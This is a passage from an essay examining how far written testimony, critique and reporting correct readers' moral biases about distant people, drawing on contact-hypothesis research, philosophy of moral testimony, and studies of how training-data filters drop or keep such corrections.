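Hardly anyone who reads about a famine will ever meet its victims, so premise 2 holds only if correction by people nearby transfers to concern for people far away.

The best-known test of transfer comes from northern Iraq, where many Christians believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit in the Islamic State attacks that drove them from their homes. Mousa organized two-month football leagues for displaced Christian players (*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, 2020). She gave every team three extra players, randomly assigning Muslims to some teams and more Christians to the others.

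The mixed teams changed how Christians behaved within the league. Six months after it ended, those who had had Muslim teammates were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims every week. They were also 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, so the effect reached players outside their own team.

Mousa found little evidence of any effect outside football. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul, 40 minutes away by car. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use it or to come to a mixed social evening. They were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as the other players did. They did agree more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary, but Hume thought people could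 correct abstract opinions of this kind while their feelings stayed the same.

The comparison is not quite fair, because driving to Mosul takes more effort, and probably more courage, than voting for a good sport. Players on the most successful mixed teams behaved more tolerantly towards Muslim strangers, but Mousa found this in an exploratory analysis and it needs repeating. Her main result fits the wider pattern. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments, though only about a dozen allowed this, and found that contact changed behaviour and attitudes towards a whole group by 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations less than it changed outcomes that included the people met. The effect on attitudes to whole groups was still positive on average, so some transfer occurs, but it is small, and these studies tested it only as far as the next neighbourhood or town.

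Measuring prejudice also misses much of this problem. The woman in Leeds had nothing against the southern district she neglected, and a friendlier attitude would not have told her where the hunger was worst. Her colleague helped by knowing something the newspaper hadn't reported, and we don't need a meta-analysis to show that a well-informed acquaintance can do this.

Such acquaintances are unevenly distributed, though. Whether anyone in Leeds has a mother in a given district depends on colonial links, visas and who could afford to leave, and there may be nobody there from the poorest district. Fetzer and Garg concluded from their study of disaster coverage that social ties between countries help drive what the media report. If so, the foreigners a reader is most likely to know tend to come from places her newspaper already covers, and she has neither a reporter nor a colleague to tell her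 about the most neglected crises.

Nearness can also make concern worse. Smith wrote that moral feelings are most easily corrupted when a partial spectator is close by and the impartial one is far off. His example was war, in which a citizen wins his neighbours' approval by enraging the enemy and ignores what neutral countries think. Paluck and colleagues describe a similar result on a small scale in Nigeria, where Scacco and Warren gave young Christian and Muslim men 16 weeks of computer training in either mixed or single-religion classes. Prejudice did not change. Men from the mixed classes discriminated less than men from the single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes had made men discriminate more than those who took no class. Most people spend most of their time in groups more like the single-religion classes.

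Premise 2 could still be true in a more general way. Perhaps a lifetime of being contradicted by parents, classmates and colleagues teaches people to allow for the bias of their own position, a lesson they then apply to strangers without meeting anyone from the place in the news. Hume and Smith believed roughly this. The finding that contact with one group also improves attitudes toward groups not involved in the contact is some evidence for this, but it rests mostly on surveys.

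The evidence on news coverage counts against a strong version of this view. The editors who ignored the 1999 storm in India had all spent their lives dealing with people in person, and so had the American officials who sent less relief when the Olympics were on. That experience did not keep their attention in proportion to need. They might have done worse without it, but there is no way to check, since Smith's man who grew up alone is imaginary. The human advantage that premise 2 describes is therefore well supported only for people who know someone who can correct their concern, and who listen to that person. For the ordinary reader of foreign news, any advantage over a model may be slight.

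## Testimony, critique and reporting as corrections for human readers

Most people who read about a famine know nobody from the region, so if anything corrects their concern, it is probably something else they read. The reply to the argument depends on such texts, and its claim (a) is that people with lived experience wrote them. Such people certainly wrote some of them, but it is harder to say how well their writing corrected anyone. Finding a correction in training text is less reassuring if it hardly changed its intended readers.

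No single kind of writing deals with all three sources of mediated moral bias: selection, presentation and the reader's own response.

### Three corrections and what became of them

Testimony does the most to correct how people are presented, because witnesses can show themselves thinking and acting, and can explain behaviour that outsiders misread. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, did this in his *Narrative* (1845). He was astonished to meet people in the North who thought that slaves sang because they were happy, and he wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

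Douglass also explained why slaves told strangers that they were content. Colonel Edward Lloyd owned so many people that he did not know them all by sight. Douglass relates that Lloyd once met one of them on the road and asked how the colonel treated him. The man did not recognize Lloyd and said that the colonel worked him too hard. Within weeks Lloyd sold him to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master. So a visitor could have talked to dozens of slaves during a month on the plantation and gone home more deceived than before. Dealing with people in person corrects very little when they cannot safely disagree. Douglass could tell the truth in print, though he then had to leave for Britain to avoid recapture.

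Douglass's *Narrative* sold about 30,000 copies by 1860. Many people had doubted that so eloquent a lecturer could ever have been a slave, and the book settled that question. A. C. C. Thompson, who had known Douglass in Maryland, published a letter in which he called the book false but remembered its author as an unlearned slave named Frederick Bailey. Douglass thanked Thompson for confirming who he was. Nobody measured how the *Narrative* affected readers' concern for people who were still enslaved. Many buyers must have opposed slavery already, since an antislavery society published the book, and Douglass was also speaking to large audiences in person. Abolition came twenty years after the book was published, following a civil war, and no historian can isolate the book's effect.

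The Kenyan writer Binyavanga Wainaina used satire as critique in "How to Write About Africa", which the magazine Granta published in 2005. Pretending to advise foreign authors, he told them to treat Africa as one country and to give elephants more complicated characters than people. They should include a starving woman who waits for the West to help her and talks only about her suffering, and leave out ordinary home life and any schoolchild who isn't ill.

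Satire of this kind criticizes how stories are presented. It can make a reader suspicious of the airstrip stories in her newspaper, but she won't learn from it that the hunger is worse further south. A critic can also object to which stories are chosen, as CARE does when it counts articles about neglected crises, but the count doesn't supply the missing stories.

Wainaina's essay became one of the most widely shared pieces Granta ever published, and he later complained that strangers kept asking him to approve their own writing about Africa. It is unclear whether the essay changed that writing. Bleich and colleagues found no improvement in the tone of American coverage between 1994 and 2018, a period with the essay in the middle, but tone is a poor measure of what he was mocking. Nothias checked British and French newspapers for some of the same faults and mostly didn't find them. Both may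 be right, since Wainaina was aiming at books and magazine features as much as at news. But a reader who applied his satire to every report from Nairobi would overcorrect, replacing a stereotype of Africa with a stereotype of reporting on it.

Reporting helps most with biased selection, because it can supply what earlier coverage left out. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his private possession and presented it to Europe as a campaign against the slave trade. Missionaries had published accounts of atrocities there, but governments found them easy to ignore. In 1903 the British Foreign Office sent its consul, Roger Casement, up the river to investigate. He hired a steamer from American missionaries so that he would not depend on the state's own transport. He remembered one settlement having about 5,000 people in 1887, and it now had fewer than 600. Villagers told him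 that soldiers took hostages to enforce rubber quotas and cut off people's hands.

The Foreign Office published Casement's report in February 1904, after replacing the names of witnesses and places with letters. The change angered Casement and made the evidence easier to dismiss. Of the three texts, this report had the clearest effects. The journalist E. D. Morel founded the Congo Reform Association the next month, with Casement's encouragement. Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry, which confirmed the main findings in 1905, and Belgium took the colony from him in 1908. Missionaries' photographs and Morel's campaigning also contributed much to this outcome, and forced labour continued under Belgian rule. Still, the report led a fairly small number of officials and campaigners to act, and it didn't need to change how the average British reader felt to do so.

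Claim (a) is therefore true of some important corrections. Testimony, critique and reporting also overlap. Casement's report contains statements from villagers who had no other way to publish them, and Douglass argued against slavery as well as describing it. The three cases are famous because they found readers, so they can't show how the typical written correction fares.

### Taking someone's word for it

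A reader in 1845 could not check what Frederick Douglass wrote about slavery, so she had to decide whether to believe him. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison wrote a preface to vouch for him. Nobody doubts that a reader can learn about beatings or rations from a reliable witness, but philosophers disagree about whether she should take someone's word on a moral question.

In "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999), Karen Jones defended relying on moral testimony with the example of Peter. Hills describes the case in *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate. Peter sincerely opposes sexism and racism but is bad at recognizing them, and misses most instances that aren't egregious. Women tell him that certain men are sexist, but he cannot see it. If he insists on seeing it for himself before believing them, he will go on treating those men as decent. Jones thinks he can learn the truth by trusting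 the women. A reader who finds a famine photograph respectful is in much the same position when a critic objects to it.

Peter can compare the women's judgements with his own in the cases plain enough for him to see. If they are reliable there, he has some reason to trust them on the rest. Someone who reads a single essay by a stranger has no such track record to check.

The philosopher Eric Wiland (1999) objected that the paper did not distinguish moral testimony from moral advice. Jones (1999), in *Reply to Wiland*, accepted the distinction: "these men are sexist" is testimony, while telling a friend what she ought to do is advice. Books are better suited to testimony than to advice, because good advice usually depends on knowing the asker's circumstances.

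Hills reports that some philosophers who find it odd to trust moral testimony think it unacceptable, while others think it merely less than ideal. Her own argument concerns understanding. In an earlier paper she imagined Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but begins to suspect that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. She may now know that it is wrong, but she does not understand why. To understand, she would have to be able to explain the reasons in her own words and use them to reach the right conclusion in a similar case. Hills thinks this matters because a good person acts for the reasons that make an act right, and Eleanor acts on her friend's say-so.

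Simply deferring to a critic is a practical problem even for readers who don't share that view of good character. A reader who accepts a critic's verdict that one photograph is demeaning will be no better at judging the next one, but if she understands why it is demeaning, she may be able to judge photographs from a famine that no critic has written about yet.

The philosopher Kenneth Boyd offers a reply in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*. He distinguishes deferring to a speaker from cooperating with one, and argues that cooperation can produce understanding because the hearer comes to grasp the reasons as well as the conclusion. Good written corrections often supply reasons. Douglass said that the songs were sad and also explained what slaves risked by complaining. A reader who follows his explanation can apply it to cheerful workers in a factory owner's brochure.

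A reader can follow a written argument, but she can't ask Douglass about the brochure. Jones and Schroeter (2014) also defend the idea that people can acquire moral reasons secondhand. They think the debate has underestimated what is at stake because it overlooks how members of a moral community deliberate and decide together. Their account applies better to Peter than to someone alone with a book, because the women can deliberate with him.

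In *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, Erich Matthew Jones (2025) goes further. He argues that if testimony can justify beliefs about ordinary facts, moral testimony is no more problematic, and that philosophers should take seriously the idea that all justification for moral belief starts from testimony. If he is right, moral beliefs are not defective just because they come entirely from other people's words. The reply depends on this, but it also requires the beliefs to affect conduct, which justified beliefs don't always do.

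The dispute matters less for selection than for presentation. The woman in Leeds mainly lacked a fact, that the hunger was worse further south, and Hills does not object to learning facts from others. Hills's argument counts most against critiques that readers accept without following the reasoning.

### What reading and watching do to prejudice

Several research programmes have measured how far people's prejudices change without meeting anyone from the group concerned. *Mediated contact* is contact with members of another group through media, such as following a Muslim character through a television series. In *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice*, Banas and colleagues pooled 79 results from 21,857 participants. Favourable portrayals reduced prejudice (a correlation of −0.23), and unfavourable ones increased it (0.31). The effects did not differ significantly with length of exposure,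 or between viewers who felt they knew a character and viewers who watched someone else interact with the other group.

*Extended contact* means knowing that someone in one's own group has a friend in another. A cousin of the woman in Leeds who had heard about her friendship with the colleague, but had never met the colleague, would have extended contact. *The Extended Contact Hypothesis* (Zhou, Page-Gould and colleagues, 2019) combined 248 estimates from 115 studies and found a correlation of 0.25 between extended contact and better attitudes toward the other group. People with extended contact often have friends in the other group themselves, and controlling for those friendships reduced the correlation to 0.17.

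For comparison, Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice* (2026) pooled 61 randomized experiments on face-to-face contact. The table puts all the averages on one scale, using the standard conversion from correlations to standard deviations.

| Kind of contact | Evidence pooled | Average improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable portrayals in media | 79 results, including unfavourable portrayals | about 0.47 |
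| Extended, with direct friendship removed | 115 studies | about 0.35 |
| Face to face | 61 experiments | 0.29 |
| Face to face, preregistered experiments only | a subset of the 61 | 0.15 |

It is hard to believe that watching a Muslim character on television does more good than spending time with a Muslim, as the table implies if taken literally. The rows differ in how researchers got their numbers at least as much as in the kind of contact. Clochard found signs that journals and authors had favoured positive results, and preregistered experiments gave about half the overall average. Lowe's stricter analysis of preregistered contact experiments, some of them online, gave only 0.08. If the media estimate shrank in the same proportion as Clochard's, it would fall from 0.47 to about 0.25, though this is only a guess.

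Much of the evidence on extended contact is also open to doubt because tolerant people may be quicker to notice or remember cross-group friendships. This could explain why Zhou and colleagues found a stronger relationship with attitudes when people reported how many of these friendships they perceived than when researchers counted actual ones. Zhou and colleagues instead take the result to mean that perception is important, which would help writers, who can tell readers about friendships. The doubt is less serious for mediated contact, where experiments produced larger effects than surveys did.

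Unfavourable portrayals had at least as strong an effect as favourable ones in the pooled results. A written correction therefore competes with everything else its readers see, and someone who reads one corrective essay during a year of unfavourable coverage may still end up more biased than she started.

It is less certain whether the improvement lasts. In *Can we really reduce ethnic prejudice outside the lab?*, Lemmer and Wagner reviewed programmes in real-world settings and found that both direct and indirect contact improved ethnic attitudes, and that the changes lasted at least a month. However, only 25 of their comparisons, with 1,650 participants, measured attitudes that long afterwards, while 123 measured them soon after a programme ended. *Combating Hateful Attitudes and Online Browsing Behavior* describes an experiment in which participants watched a short video of a college student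 talking about his experiences with antisemitism, then related them to their own experiences. Antisemitic attitudes fell, but the researchers found no evidence of the change two weeks later.

Personal stories seem to help campaigners change minds. In earlier field experiments, canvassers talked with people about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people, exchanging stories without judging what anyone said. These conversations reduced prejudice by only 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations, but in one experiment the effect lasted at least four months. The canvassers had used several kinds of story at once. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, tested them separately in three field experiments and a survey experiment. Their evidence favours "perspective-getting", in which a person hears about the experiences of someone in the other group. In the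 alternatives, the listener has to do more, such as recall a similar experience of his own.

Encouragingly, perspective-getting worked, and it is the strategy closest to reading testimony. In the field, though, a live canvasser told the story and then listened.

*When Hearts Meet Minds* reports experiments with nearly 15,000 Americans that compared perspective-getting through stories with plain information correcting a common misperception about refugees. The experiments measured warmth towards refugees, policy preferences, behaviour and the misperception itself. Stories and information changed different outcomes, which fits the idea that testimony and reporting serve different purposes. People who received both got the benefits of both, but neither made the other more effective.

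Conversation can reduce prejudice even when the other party is a language model. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to discuss either undocumented immigration or smartphones with a model. The conversation about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, and five weeks later those participants still scored about 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. Participants were reading text, as they would in a printed essay, but the model wrote it in response to what they had just typed.

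### An ethics class and its lunch receipts

Most of this research measures attitudes, and people can report better attitudes without acting on them. Some of the best evidence on behavior concerns the ethics of eating factory-farmed meat rather than bias about distant people. These studies test whether a written argument can change what readers do when nobody is asking them about it.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read a ten-page essay by the philosopher James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it in class for 50 minutes and could watch an optional film. The other did the same with an essay and film on charitable giving. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants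 for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were mostly full meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other.

Schwitzgebel had predicted they would find nothing. In his earlier research, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

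The first study could not separate the effect of the essay from the effects of the film and the teaching assistants who led the discussions, all of whom were vegetarians. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*) therefore repeated it with 730 students and mostly meat-eating assistants. All the students read Rachels, and half of the classes began with an eleven-minute film that included footage from factory farms. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of the students' purchases overall, but hardly changed in a comparison group of 226 students. Students whose assistants ate meat also bought less of it.

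With the film, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 21%. Without it, the share fell from 30% to 25%, which was barely statistically significant, and for purchases of $4.99 or more the change without the film could easily have been due to chance. The receipts covered only 113 of the students, so the film's contribution is uncertain. Opinions shifted just as much without the film. Across both groups, the share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. One Humean guess is that an argument is enough to correct what people say, but that they need to see something before they change what they do.

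Students' purchases also differed from what they said in another way. Among students who agreed to give up factory-farmed meat for the next month, or eat it at most once a week, 17% of purchases still contained meat, compared with 26% among the rest. The difference is real, but smaller than one would expect from what they agreed to do.

Neither study tested reading alone. Every student in the meat groups also spent most of an hour arguing about the essay with classmates, and there is some evidence that classmates influenced one another. At the end of class, the assistants in the second study invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, and that this seemed to lead others to do the same.

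The effect also may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante in which 215 economics students either heard about the climate and health effects of meat or had a class on inequality. Among those who heard about meat, it fell from about 58% to 54% of purchases, then slowly returned to its old level by the end of the year. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a summary of a meta-analysis of the most rigorous trials, concludes that no persuasive message is yet a well-validated way to reduce consumption of meat and animal products. Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that two outside evaluators criticized that meta-analysis and wanted a more systematic approach. The Riverside result is probably real, but it comes from one kind of student in southern California and concerns one choice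 that is unusually easy to measure.

### Corrections that misfire

The remaining source of mediated moral bias is the reader's own response. A writer can try to correct this bias by telling readers about it, which Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Half the letters described Rokia, and half gave figures on hunger in Africa. Half of each kind began with a short lesson on the identifiable victim effect. The lesson contrasted the $700,000 that Americans sent for "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas, with the weak reaction to the thousands of children who die in car accidents.

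Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the figures. With it, they gave $1.36 and $1.26. In one sense the correction worked, because people now gave about the same to both appeals. But they did so mainly by giving Rokia less than half as much, and the larger group received only nine cents more.

The lesson had said that people react more strongly to individuals, which readers might have taken to mean "too strongly". So the researchers repeated it with another 99 people, but told some of them that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference. In a further experiment, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had just answered questions about their feelings, while gifts in response to statistics did not change. The researchers explain this by suggesting that thinking can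 reduce sympathy but cannot easily create it.

This is a good example of how a critique can fail, but the evidence is shaky. Each group had only about 30 people, and the later replication by Maier and colleagues found no preference for Rokia, so a lesson about favouring her may have had nothing to correct. In the more common case of mediated moral bias, people feel little for victims of another nationality, race or class. *Sympathy and callousness* contains a more hopeful conjecture about this case, that deliberation might raise giving by making people recognize a claim they had not felt.

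The lesson showed readers that their concern was inconsistent, but not whether to correct this by caring more or caring less, and caring less was easier. Douglass, Wainaina and Casement all made clear who deserved more concern than they were getting.

A correction can also change a belief without fully changing the attitude it produced. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received negative political information that was then discredited. They accepted the correction, but the false information still influenced their attitudes, an effect Thorson calls a *belief echo*. It occurred even when the correction came immediately, which is the best fact-checkers can hope for.

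van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, propose an explanation. On hearing that a politician took a bribe, people spontaneously infer something more general, for example that he is a dishonest man, and the inference can survive after they stop believing in the bribe. If this is right, it applies with some force to coverage of distant people. Someone who reads about a riot that never happened may conclude that the people there are violent. A correction withdraws the riot, but no journalist ever wrote down the conclusion, so there is nothing to retract.

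The woman in Leeds may be a harder case than a belief echo because her newspaper's stories were true. Learning about one kitchen gives her a reason to stop picturing the people there as helpless, but it doesn't show that any report was wrong. A writer probably has to address an inference like that directly to undo it, as Douglass did with the singing.

### What readers bring to the page

Written corrections work on people at least sometimes, usually by a small amount. These studies don't show that text alone is enough, because nobody in them had only text. The Riverside students had classmates to argue with, and the canvassers' listeners had a person talking to them at the door. Even someone who reads alone has spent years getting hungry, hurting and comforting other people, and being told she is wrong. A text may be able to redirect the concern that this experience formed without being able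 to create it.

Levelling down and belief echoes are habits of human readers, and these failures do not automatically carry over either. A system that learns from text in another way could lack them or have worse ones.

Douglass wrote that as a child he slept on a clay floor without a blanket, and that frost cracked his feet so badly that "the pen with which I am writing might be laid in the gashes". Anyone could read this as a measurement of the gashes, but most readers also draw on their own experience of having feet and being cold. No experimenter can remove that experience from a human reader to find out how much of the sentence's effect depends on it.

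## Which corrections are written down and reach training data

Claim (b) in the reply is that written corrections are in training text. This is easy to believe of Douglass's *Narrative*, which is famous, out of copyright and free on many websites. The sister's essay about the kitchen is a more typical case. It can correct a model's picture of the famine only if all of these things happen:

1. Someone in a position to know notices the distortion.
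2. She writes down what is wrong.
3. Somebody publishes it.
4. Developers collect it with the rest of their training text.
5. Their filters keep it.
6. Something connects it to the stories it corrects, so that a model doesn't learn them as unrelated documents.

Researchers have studied most of these steps, but separately and in different fields.

### Testimony that never reaches print

People who live through an experience may still lack the concepts they need to notice when it is distorted. Before medicine recognized post-partum depression, women who suffered from it had no accepted name for what was wrong, and their husbands, doctors and friends treated them with suspicion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives this as a case of *hermeneutical injustice*, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves people unable to make sense of part of their own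 lives. Such a woman could hardly have written to a magazine to complain that it misrepresented depressed mothers.

Even someone who knows what is wrong may find that nobody believes her. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses a scene from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition rather than fact. Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when a hearer's prejudice makes him give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. This wrongs the speaker, and the hearer may miss knowledge she could have given him. The father probably means to be kind, and Fricker argues that such stereotypes can influence people who don't consciously accept them. So an editor could reject the sister's essay as too emotional and still sincerely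 believe that he respects her.

Other people expect this response and say less. Kristie Dotson (2011), in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, traces silencing to ignorant hearers who fail to give speakers what they need from an audience. *Testimonial quieting* occurs when an audience does not recognize a speaker as someone who knows, and *testimonial smothering* when a speaker limits her account to what her audience seems able to understand. In The Feminist Wire's *Feminists We Love*, Dotson recalls becoming homeless at 15, when her mother and baby sister lived in a car while she and her older sister went to relatives. She tried to tell people what the family needed, but even some who wanted to help did not know how to listen, and she eventually stopped talking. *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* offers smothering as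 a possible reason why so few patients tell clinicians about abuse at home.

Smothering is the more troublesome of the two for a written record. If a newspaper refuses the sister's essay, she may still post it somewhere. But if a charity worker asks one of the women at the kitchen about hunger, she may talk only about hunger because that is plainly what he came for. His write-up will then look like complete first-hand testimony and confirm the stereotype. Neither Fricker nor Dotson measured how often such things happen, and it is hard to see how anyone could count accounts that people never gave. Their arguments give good reason to expect losses but don't establish how large they are.

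Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, thought that even the testimony people do write was unrepresentative. In his last book, *The Drowned and the Saved*, he observed that prisoners with some privilege were a small minority in the camps but a majority of the survivors, according to the Los Angeles Times' review, *To Survive Was to Lose the Right to Speak* (1987). His own training had won him a post in a chemical works, and several of the most detailed histories of the camps came from people who had worked in the camp offices. Clive James, in *Primo Levi's Last Will and Testament*, quotes Levi's conclusion: "We, the survivors, are not the true witnesses." According to The Conversation's *70 years on, Primo Levi's If This Is a Man*, Levi thought this made survivors' duty to testify more urgent.

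The same selection can happen in a famine. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people in a district have good schooling and a relative abroad, and that half of them leave a written account, compared with 2% of the other 950. The small group then writes 25 accounts and everybody else writes 19. A twentieth of the district supplies more than half of its testimony, so the record would be lopsided even if every account were true. The sister can also write about her mother's neighbours, which helps, but only about what she and her mother were able to see.

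### Errors that newspapers leave standing

Newspapers have a routine for publishing corrections, but they correct few of the stories that contain errors. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, examined 3,600 locally produced stories from ten American dailies. According to Slate, researchers asked a main source for each story, someone with first-hand knowledge of the events, what the paper had got wrong. About 69% replied, and they reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of those the replies covered. The newspapers had corrected 23 of the 1,220 stories, or less than 2%.

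Most of the sources had not asked for a correction. The 130 who said they had, about one for every nine flawed stories, got four corrections in total. In *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting*, Scott Maier (2009) contrasts this with surveys in which most American editors and reporters said that a correction "always" follows a detected error. He also mentions that the Washington Post's ombudsman had found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some about five years old.

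Maier relied on the sources to identify errors. Most of the errors were small, such as a wrong age or job title, and papers may have left them uncorrected for that reason. On the other hand, these sources mostly lived near the newspaper and could call it, which people in a famine district usually cannot do. Slate reports that the New York Times printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Its columnist attributes the increase to the paper's email address and free phone line rather than to worse reporting. If he is right, the number of corrections on record depends a good deal on how easy it is to ask for one.

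### What developers collect and what they throw away

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which leaves out corrections made only on local radio or in a church hall. Some groups also publish more on the web than others. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) gathered 10.3 million English-language websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. Most of the sites were from the United States and the United Kingdom, and three quarters belonged to organizations rather than individuals.

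Language makes a bigger difference. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran a standard English filter on a sample of Common Crawl, and it kept 28.2% of the text. If the sister wrote her essay in her mother's language, a developer building an English model would filter it out at this step. A developer building a multilingual model might keep it.

A filter that discarded nine documents in ten at random would, on average, preserve the balance between the airstrip stories and the essays criticising them. But it would cut a thousand stories to about a hundred and probably remove a single essay entirely, so even random filtering can eliminate rare corrections. A filter does more harm if it removes corrections at a higher rate than the stories they correct.

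The best-known evidence of unequal removal comes from word-list filtering, a method that is now old. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied C4, a large collection of web text whose makers had deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Among the deleted pages that mentioned lesbians or gay men, a sizeable minority were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. The dialect figures come from software trained on tweets, so they describe a page's wording, not who wrote it. Word lists are particularly bad at preserving critique, because anyone who objects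 to a slur in print is likely to quote it.

Lucy and colleagues tested ten other filters, some of which score a page by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users had linked to. Several gave low scores to pages from Asia. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because it misclassified pages that mixed languages and English text full of foreign names. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored slightly lower. But they found no significant link with a country's wealth, and they were surprised that the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organizations'.

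Some of these filters would also have favoured corrections written by journalists, essayists and historians. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages under a filter modelled on the one for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, 38% of pages by news correspondents survived, as did 34% of those by essayists and by historians. Under another filter, the bottom-scoring tenth included 21% of pages from a cluster made up largely of personal blogs. Such filters would favour the journalist who reached the south, and might favour the academic. The sister's correction would be more likely to survive in a magazine than on a blog. But the filters would also favour the airstrip reporter's stories, because he is a correspondent too.

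By 2025 and 2026, developers with well-documented methods relied mainly on trained classifiers, small programs that score documents for quality. Mohri and colleagues reproduced one such procedure. Rules about language, repetition and common English words left 13% of their sample, and then removing duplicates and low-scoring pages left 2.1%. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the output of this procedure among the sources for OLMo 2, an openly documented model. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers that model's successor, describes sorting web pages into 24 topics, dividing each topic into 20 quality tiers, and choosing how much to take from each of the 480 groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can also ask a language model to grade documents against a written definition of quality. It repeats the older finding that filters built on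 Wikipedia and popular web pages favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

No audit has shown how these newer methods treat testimony or critique. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues come closest in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), where they ran four published filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. One sentence flagged for removal described the hostile reception that a Black woman got in the early 1970s for singing frankly about sex. Two annotators judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. For 16 sentences, they gave first-person testimony as the reason.

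Stranisci and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that filters erase marginalized groups. The clearest pattern came from a list of sexual words, the same kind of list that C4's makers used. It flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The other filters did not consistently show this gap, and a list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't measure how much of all writing about transgender people is removed. Two student interns annotated the sample, which deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed. The audit is good evidence that word lists remain crude, but weaker evidence about a 2026 training run that uses a quality classifier.

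Filtering may become less important. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did best with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample. Adding pages with their words in random order even helped some of these larger models. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an entire 240-trillion-token archive (a token is a word or part of a word) could become the better choice at around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, far more than developers use today. They measured how well the models predicted text, not how the models treated people. But if developers stop filtering, more of the discarded essays will return to the training data, along with everything else the filters removed.

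### Corrections that come loose from their errors

The most detailed evidence on whether corrections stay connected to errors comes from official documents. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, examined three kinds of correction: the European Union's corrigenda, which state what a published law should have said; verified errata to internet standards; and retractions of scientific papers. A corrigendum doesn't change the original publication, so anyone who collects only the original gets the error without the correction.

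Gracia searched EurlexResources, a legal dataset for training language models, for errors that the EU had corrected in the French, Italian or English version of a law. He could tell the faulty wording from the corrected one in 2,082 cases, and the dataset had the faulty wording in 1,989 of them (95.5%). For example, the French version of one directive requires people to keep records for at least one year instead of two. In a random sample of 100 errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding errors of scope, the most debatable category, leaves 20.

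The 95.5% is not very surprising, because the dataset consists of laws as first published, so most of the errors were bound to be there. Gracia found no corrigenda in the files he checked, although the EU's own website links laws to their corrigenda. Errors were much rarer on the open web, where he found copies of at least 124 of 1,764 faulty passages (about 116 after a further check). He also found 60 of 2,321 errors in internet standards, and the corrected wording appeared on a later page for only two of the 60.

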